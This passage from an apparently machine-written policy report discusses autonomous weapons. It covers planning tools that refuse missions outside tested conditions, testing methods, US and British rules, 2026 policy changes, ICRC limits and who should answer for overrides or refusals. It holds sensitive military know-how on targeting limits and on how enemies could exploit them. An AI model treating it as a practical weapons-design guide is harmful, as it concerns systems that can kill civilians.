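| The search area includes a town | The planner can redraw it | The weapon refuses to launch, or ends the mission |
| Someone changes the recogniser after planning | Missed | Caught by the fingerprint |
| Fog arrives after launch | Missed | Caught if the sensors can measure it |
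| Traffic is heavier than forecast | Missed | Caught if the weapon can count vehicles |
| A commander has good reason to allow an exception | The commander can approve it | Nobody can approve it without a link |

If a military can have only one check, putting it in the planning tool would prevent more wasted missions, since the planner still has time to change the plan. But the military can't rely on that check if anything changes after planning. With both checks, the tool can show why a plan was refused, and the weapon can enforce the agreed limits. The two checks aren't fully independent, because if testers wrote the wrong sun angle into the envelope, both will use it.

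The weapon needs to respond to worsening conditions before they cross a limit. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes research on self-driving cars that reduce what they do as they near the limits of their operating conditions. It also cites evidence that the timing of an emergency stop affects its safety. A weapon could similarly stop making new attacks a few minutes before the light becomes too low.

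Traffic needs a different kind of limit. In the earlier example of a recogniser that attacks one in 200 of the civilian vehicles it meets, a 5% cap allowed a search of about 17 km² in late-morning traffic. If the weapon finds twice as many vehicles, that area is twice as risky as planned. The mission file could instead limit the number of vehicles:

N = p / q = 0.05 / 0.005 = 10

The weapon would stop searching once it had met ten civilian vehicles. In heavy traffic it would stop before reaching the original area limit, which would still apply on empty roads. This works only if the weapon counts vehicles reliably, so testers would have to measure how many it misses.

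Up-to-date reconnaissance can help when planners have chosen a particular target. Britton and colleagues propose sending the weapon a list of the objects around the target, including those it must avoid. The weapon would compare the list with what its sensors detect and calculate a confidence level for the match. The rules of engagement could forbid an attack below a set level. A poor match might mean that the scene has changed since the planners last saw it. This method is less useful for a weapon that searches a wide area for any target of a given type, because there may be no such list.

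### Testing the whole chain

Evaluators should test the planning tool and the weapon together, using missions for which they have worked out the right response independently. The table gives examples for an envelope that requires the sun to be at least 10° above the horizon.

| Test | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Sun at 10.1°, everything else inside | The tool produces the file |
| Sun at 9.9° | The tool refuses and names the limit |
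| Every condition appears in some envelope entry, but no entry covers them all | The tool refuses |
| No weather forecast | The tool blocks the file and asks for one |
| Different recogniser loaded after planning | The weapon refuses to launch |
| One coordinate changed after signing | The weapon rejects the file |
| Correctly signed file from yesterday | The weapon rejects it as expired |
| Update in flight adds ground without a new check | The weapon keeps its old search area |
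| Computer restarts during the search | No attack until the checks pass again |
| Contact lost until permission expires | The weapon follows its preset default |

Testers should repeat the tests on both sides of every limit and change several conditions at once. NASA asks for similar evidence for safety-critical software, including tests of abnormal situations and of faults that engineers introduce on purpose. Singletary and colleagues' flights are a good model because the pilots tried hard to break the limits.

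Evaluators can adapt Dario and colleagues' measures to score the results. Suppose they run 1,000 missions, of which 200 are outside the limits. The tool stops 190 of those but also refuses 40 of the 800 missions within the limits. Missed violations are 1% of all missions, and wrongful refusals are 4%. If only 20 missions had been outside the limits, the same tool would probably have missed just one, or 0.1% of all missions, and would look ten times safer. Evaluators should therefore also report the share of violations the tool missed and the share of permitted missions it refused, which are both 5% in this example.

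To be 95% confident that the tool catches more than 99% of violations, evaluators need to test it on 299 different missions outside the limits and see it catch every one. They should draw these missions at random from the kinds that planners request. Deliberately difficult cases are better for finding faults, but they don't show how often faults would occur in use.

Some wrongful refusals come from software errors, such as a misread map. In others, the tool applies the envelope correctly, but the recogniser would have worked anyway. Evaluators can find the second kind only by testing the recogniser in the refused conditions, for example on captive flights.

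Overrides should be counted separately, by limit and by unit. In exercises with real planners, evaluators can also look for refused missions resubmitted with a more optimistic forecast. They should check that lifting one limit leaves the others in force, and that the override lapses if anyone edits the mission.

Finally, evaluators should repeat a sample of the tests with the real weapon hardware connected to a simulated flight, and record the commands that reach the navigation system. In December 2020, the Golden Horde bombs would have passed a test of the decision software alone.

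## Who sets the limits and who may lift them

Before software can enforce a limit, someone has to choose it and decide who may lift it. The main rules for the US armed forces are in Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version assigns duties to designers, testers and commanders, but largely leaves them to decide what happens when a planner asks for a mission outside the tested conditions.

### What the US directive requires

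The Department of Defense directive comes closest to limiting missions in requiring testing and training to give enough confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within a timeframe, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intend. If the weapon can't do so, it must end the attack or get more operator input before continuing.

The provision requires the weapon to stay within the planner's settings but doesn't restrict what the planner may enter. Suppose testers have tried a weapon only over fields in daylight, and a planner draws a search area around a town and sets a window from midnight to 2 am. A weapon that stays inside the area and stops at 2 am complies with the provision.

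The directive also requires two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to review and approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ enough to put it outside the earlier approval.

That list resembles the fields of a validity envelope, and a military could use it to choose its hard limits. But the officials review weapons, not missions. A planner who sends an unmodified weapon over a new kind of terrain has not obviously created a new version of it. An approval may also cover more than the tests did. If officials approved a weapon for "open country" and testers flew it only over dry farmland, a mission over snow would be approved but untested.

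The directive sets no threshold for a substantial difference, so a unit that retrains a recogniser in the field might reasonably call the change a routine update. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate testing requirements.

Designers must also fit anti-tamper mechanisms suited to the harm that an unintended attack or outside interference could cause. Digital signatures and software fingerprints would help meet this requirement. However, the provision protects whatever limits a weapon already has and doesn't require any particular ones. It is aimed at "unauthorized parties", which don't include a commander with the authority to lift a limit.

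The table shows how a mission outside the validity envelope could still comply with each provision.

| Provision | Main requirement | Why the mission might still comply |
|---|---|---|
| Time, area and other constraints | The weapon keeps to what the commander and operator intend | They intended these settings |
| New senior review | Officials review substantially different versions | Nobody has modified the weapon |
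| Anti-tamper | Designers guard against interference | Nobody has interfered |
| Operator's screen | Trained operators can understand it and see the system's status | It shows a warning |
| Commanders' duties | Commanders use the weapon consistently with its design and testing | It probably wouldn't, but the directive doesn't require software to stop it |

The last row is the strongest basis for a hard limit, but a military could also try to meet that duty through training, written orders or a checklist. The directive mentions mission planning only briefly, telling commanders to integrate these weapons into it "as appropriate". It also excludes systems that aren't weapons, so it may not cover a planning tool considered on its own. CSIS's proposal to count targeting software as part of the weapon could change that, depending on how the Pentagon worded it.

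A planning tool could help enforce the existing distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous use. Weapons intended only for semi-autonomous use don't need the senior review, but Just Security points out that some of them could operate autonomously and are restricted only by doctrine and policy. If a weapon is approved only for targets that an operator has selected, the tool could reject any mission file that gives it a target class and an area to search. This check wouldn't need data on the recogniser's error rates.

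### An overdue revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. No new version appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules. The Pentagon may have made changes that it hasn't announced, although a law passed in 2023 requires it to tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days.

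Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, called it "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). By contrast, Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, describes the new order as a sweeping revision of the previous administration's guardrails. The law firm Crowell & Moring's client briefing *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) warns that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war.

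The memorandum can be cited on both sides of the argument over tested limits. It calls for rigorous testing and for reliable AI, which it defines as performing without failure "under given conditions". A validity envelope records those conditions. But the memorandum also calls for robust AI, which keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", and it tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. An official could cite these passages against a hard limit, but that would be a mistake, because requiring a recogniser to be robust doesn't make it robust. It would be better to test the recogniser in more conditions and widen the envelope where it does well.

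A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire and civilian harm if it shortened testing. He also asked whether opponents might deliberately provoke such incidents to get host countries to restrict American bases and flights, and whether allies are briefed about autonomous weapons on their territory. The directive gives those allies no role in setting limits. A planning tool could store a host government's exclusions, such as a border strip or a refugee camp, alongside the envelope.

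Congress has been working on rules of its own. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's review process into law and require weapons to have:

- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or end an attack
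- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The committee also wants a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Much of this came from a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into its draft. A provision from Senator Mark Kelly is meant to keep people in authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

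These rules don't appear to have become law by early December. Both chambers have to agree on a single text of the defence bill, and in doing so they can change or remove provisions in a committee's draft.

Even if they pass unchanged, they wouldn't require a planning tool to refuse a mission. They mainly cover what people can see and do once a weapon is operating. Monitoring and intervening would be difficult if the weapon lost its radio link, which is when limits set before launch matter most. The record-keeping rule could be more useful, because if investigators can see the mission file, the envelope and any override, they can find out whether a mistaken attack took place inside the tested conditions.

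Rules also need people to apply them. The draft gives an important role to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, but the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. With fewer testers, envelopes would be narrower and go out of date sooner. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reports that Congress's watchdog found in October that the AI weapons and other projects it surveyed, which included target recognition, don't always closely follow the Pentagon's existing guidelines.

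### A maker's lock and a military limit

In January 2026, Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

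The June memorandum addresses this kind of dispute by directing agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on for their missions. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year.

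Whether this rules out a planning tool that refuses missions depends on who controls the refusal. A maker's lock is a restriction that a company can keep in place against the military's wishes, for example through a licence, a remote switch or a secret key that only the company holds. A military limit is one that the armed forces have chosen and can change. The planner may see the same message on screen in both cases.

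The phrase about government knowledge and approval could apply only to modifying a system, or also to preventing its use. If it applies only to modifying, a company couldn't hold a lock even if the Pentagon had asked for one. A limit set by the military seems acceptable on either reading, because the company has no power to enforce it or keep it in force.

A company could end up with such a power by accident. Suppose each validity envelope expires after six months, the tool then rejects every mission, and only the manufacturer can issue a new envelope. If the manufacturer goes bankrupt or argues about its fee, the weapons stop working. To avoid this, the military would need to hold the signing keys, own the test recordings and be able to produce a new envelope itself. The limits should also be in a separate file, so that changing a limit doesn't require the company to rewrite the software.

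A maker's lock, which the military can't lift, has some advantages. The company may know its recogniser's weaknesses better than anyone, and it isn't under a commander's pressure to launch. Only a restriction of this kind still holds if the military's own leaders decide to ignore the tests. But a company doesn't know what is happening on the battlefield, doesn't answer to voters for a war, and could change its mind in the middle of one.

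Without a lock, a company can still give the customer its test results, state in the contract which conditions they cover, and decline to vouch for performance in any others. A commander who uses the weapon outside those conditions then does so on the military's authority alone. The company can also refuse to sell the weapon, as long as it does so before anyone depends on it.

When the armed forces control the limits, the people who set them should have a separate chain of command from the people who want to launch. If the unit that flies the missions can also edit the limits, it can override even a hard limit when it wants to.

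That separation may become harder to keep. Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027. A single headquarters could make envelopes consistent across the services. But its mission is to build and sustain these weapons rapidly, so it is poorly placed to judge its own test results. An independent test office could approve the envelopes instead.

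### Britain, the Red Cross and the UN talks

In 2022, the British Ministry of Defence said that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". It accepted that this could mean supervising the weapon as it operates or setting its operating parameters beforehand. The second option makes mission planning very important, because the settings may be the only human control over the weapon.

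JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), sets out the ministry's rules for putting such principles into practice. It covers everything from office software to weapons and makes senior officers responsible for AI in their organisations. Like the US directive, it deals mainly with who must assess and accept risks. Neither document is designed to cover details such as how a planning tool should respond to a particular mission.

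Australia has less public guidance for units. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, compares allied policies on AI targeting and offers five draft procedures for units because there is no formal doctrine yet. If doctrine comes late, each unit may set its own limits, and one unit could approve a mission that another would refuse.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed limits that planning software could check much more directly. In 2021, it called for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. For the rest, it recommended limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of their use. It also suggested restricting them to places where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

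Three of these limits match the settings in a mission file.

| ICRC limit | Planning setting | Example of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | Target-class library | Only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks |
| Duration | Time window | No more than 30 minutes |
| Area | Search area | No more than 5 km², with no homes inside |
| Scale | Often no single setting | No more than three attacks across all the weapons in a mission |

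The times and sizes are invented because the ICRC didn't give figures. Scale needs to be checked across several mission files, because each weapon could stay within its own limits while the group makes far more attacks than anyone intended.

The ICRC's limits have a different purpose from a validity envelope. Under the ICRC's approach, a planner couldn't send a weapon after propane tanks at a petrol station even if its recogniser found them perfectly. An envelope could rule out a search for tanks in an empty, snowy field because nobody had tested the recogniser in snow. A planning tool can hold both kinds of limit, and a mission should have to satisfy both. Keeping a weapon inside its envelope is also one way to respond to the concern behind the ICRC's call to ban unpredictable weapons, since a weapon may be predictable in tested conditions and unpredictable outside them.

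The Congressional Research Service notes that a growing number of states and campaign groups want international rules on autonomous weapons or a ban. In 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president urged states to agree on a treaty by 2026. The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts landmines and bans blinding lasers. An expert group there had the task of drafting elements of an agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026.

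Negotiators weakened the draft's rules on human control shortly before the conference. In September, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported that they had removed a compulsory human check of each target before a strike, and it attributed the weaker rules to the United States and Russia. Without that check, human control would depend more on limits set before launch.

The convention's members decide by consensus, so one government can block a text that nearly all the others support. A new protocol adopted by the conference would take effect only after 20 states had consented to it, and it would bind only the states that consent. A state can set hard limits in its own planning tools without waiting for a protocol.

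### Whether commanders should be able to override

Emergencies are the most persuasive reason to let commanders lift a limit. An enemy rocket launcher may be about to fire on a crowded shelter, with no other weapon in range. A rough calculation shows when the lack of test data matters. The mission saves more lives than it costs if

s × L > R × C

where s is the chance that the weapon stops the launcher, L is the number of people the launcher would kill, R is the chance of a false attack, and C is the number of people a false attack would kill.

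Suppose L is 20, C is 5 and s is 50%. The mission saves ten lives on average. A weapon with one warhead that hits the launcher half the time can make a false attack at most half the time, so false attacks would kill at most 2.5 people on average. The commander doesn't need to know R to see that the mission would save more lives than it takes on average.

But s also comes from tests, and nobody has run them in these conditions. If the weapon would find the launcher only 10% of the time, the mission saves two lives on average and comes out ahead only if R is below 40%, so the commander does need to know R. How low R must be also depends heavily on the target. If destroying a supply lorry would save 0.4 lives on average and the weapon has a 50% chance of destroying it, R has to be below 4%, which nobody can show for an untested recogniser.

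This suggests that an emergency power should depend on the harm the commander is trying to prevent, not just on how urgent the request is. A request to strike a lorry that will be gone in ten minutes is urgent, but losing the lorry may not be a disaster. The calculation isn't a legal test, since the law of war restricts what commanders may attack even when the calculation favours an attack. The calculation also leaves out alternatives, such as a drone whose operator approves the strike.

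Another argument is that tested limits become outdated. Testers may have finished in summer, while the commander is fighting in November, when the trees are bare and the ground is muddy. The commander may know from recent missions that the recogniser still works, but the software has only the summer test results.

Faster testing would address much of this. If an aircraft can carry the seeker over 50 km² an hour, the 300 km² of tests needed for the earlier 5 km² search would take six hours. The 2,900 km² needed for a 50 km² search would take 58 flying hours, or under 15 hours each for four aircraft. That is fast enough when the season changes but far too slow when a convoy appears. Testers would also need to find similar ground where they won't come under fire.

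The directive could do more to encourage this. Before a weapon enters service, officials must verify that developers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. They must also test later changes, using automated tools where feasible. But the directive sets no deadline for those tests, so a new recogniser could be ready weeks before testing has established its limits. A military that wants fewer overrides should plan to test recognisers as quickly as it retrains them.

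Expiry dates help with outdated test limits, but a sudden cut-off could leave a unit without usable weapons overnight. It would be better to require a commander's approval to use an old entry for a few weeks before it becomes a hard limit. Overrides don't need an expiry date if each one applies only to a single mission.

An enemy may also learn the limits and park vehicles beside buildings because the weapon never searches there. Commanders may argue that a fixed rule encourages this and that they must be able to break it.

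When the enemy moves close to buildings, the recogniser doesn't get any better at working there, and civilians are closer to the target. The law of war forbids using civilians as shields, but the attacker still has a duty to protect them when the enemy breaks that rule. The commander needs a different weapon or new tests near buildings. Keeping the tested limits secret would make the enemy slower to exploit them.

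An enemy can exploit overrides too, so Gallego's concern about deliberately provoked incidents applies here. An opponent who knows that commanders lift the limits for a rocket launcher could place a decoy launcher near a busy road to provoke a strike. A hard limit is more predictable, but an enemy can't trick commanders into lifting it.

On balance, commanders should be able to override limits on light or terrain when they have evidence from nearby conditions, but not a limit on the target class or a mismatch in the recogniser's fingerprint. If the fingerprint doesn't match, they don't know which model is making the decision.

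The record of each override should include the evidence the commander had and what happened afterwards. Its value depends on whether someone outside the unit reads it and can take away the power to override.

### Who answers for a mistake

Investigators can trace a commander's decision to lift a limit. The directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. A commander who ignored a clear warning that the recogniser fails near buildings might face discipline, or prosecution if the conduct was reckless enough. An honest mistake usually isn't a war crime, though the state may still owe reparations if the attack broke international law.

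The June memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable, but the obligations it lists there concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. It doesn't specify who is accountable when a weapon strikes the wrong vehicle.

Responsibility for a refusal is harder to assign. Suppose the tool blocks a mission because of an error in a land-cover map, and rockets from the launcher that the planner wanted to attack then kill 20 people. The planner followed the rules, the software worked as its engineers intended, and the enemy fired the rockets, so there may be no offence to investigate. But somebody still had the job of keeping the map correct, and a military can decide in advance who that is.

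| What happened | Who should answer first |
|---|---|
| A commander lifted a limit without evidence, and the weapon hit a bus | The commander |
| A commander lifted a limit because of wrong test data, and the weapon hit a bus | The test team for the data; the commander if the error was obvious |
| The mission was inside the envelope, and the weapon hit a bus | Nobody, if this was within the accepted risk and the data were sound; otherwise whoever approved the envelope |
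| The tool refused a sound mission because the envelope was out of date | Whoever had the job of renewing it |
| The tool refused a sound mission because of a software fault | The manufacturer under its contract, and the officials who accepted the tool |
| Nobody could reach the officer who could lift the limit | The commander who set up the approval process |

In the third row, a false attack can happen even if nobody breaks a rule. A 5% cap means somebody accepted up to a one-in-20 chance of a false attack. That person should be senior enough to defend the figure in public, and their name should be in the envelope. Otherwise the planner may be blamed for a risk that someone else chose.

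Planners who obey a hard limit shouldn't be punished for what the enemy does next. If they expect to be, they will look for ways round the software. Commanders need some protection too, because if every override leads to an inquiry and no refusal ever does, refusing will always be safer for their careers. Commanders can also feel pressure to override, since they know the soldiers who die after a refusal and may never learn the names of civilians who die after an override. The same reviewers should therefore examine samples of both refusals and overrides.
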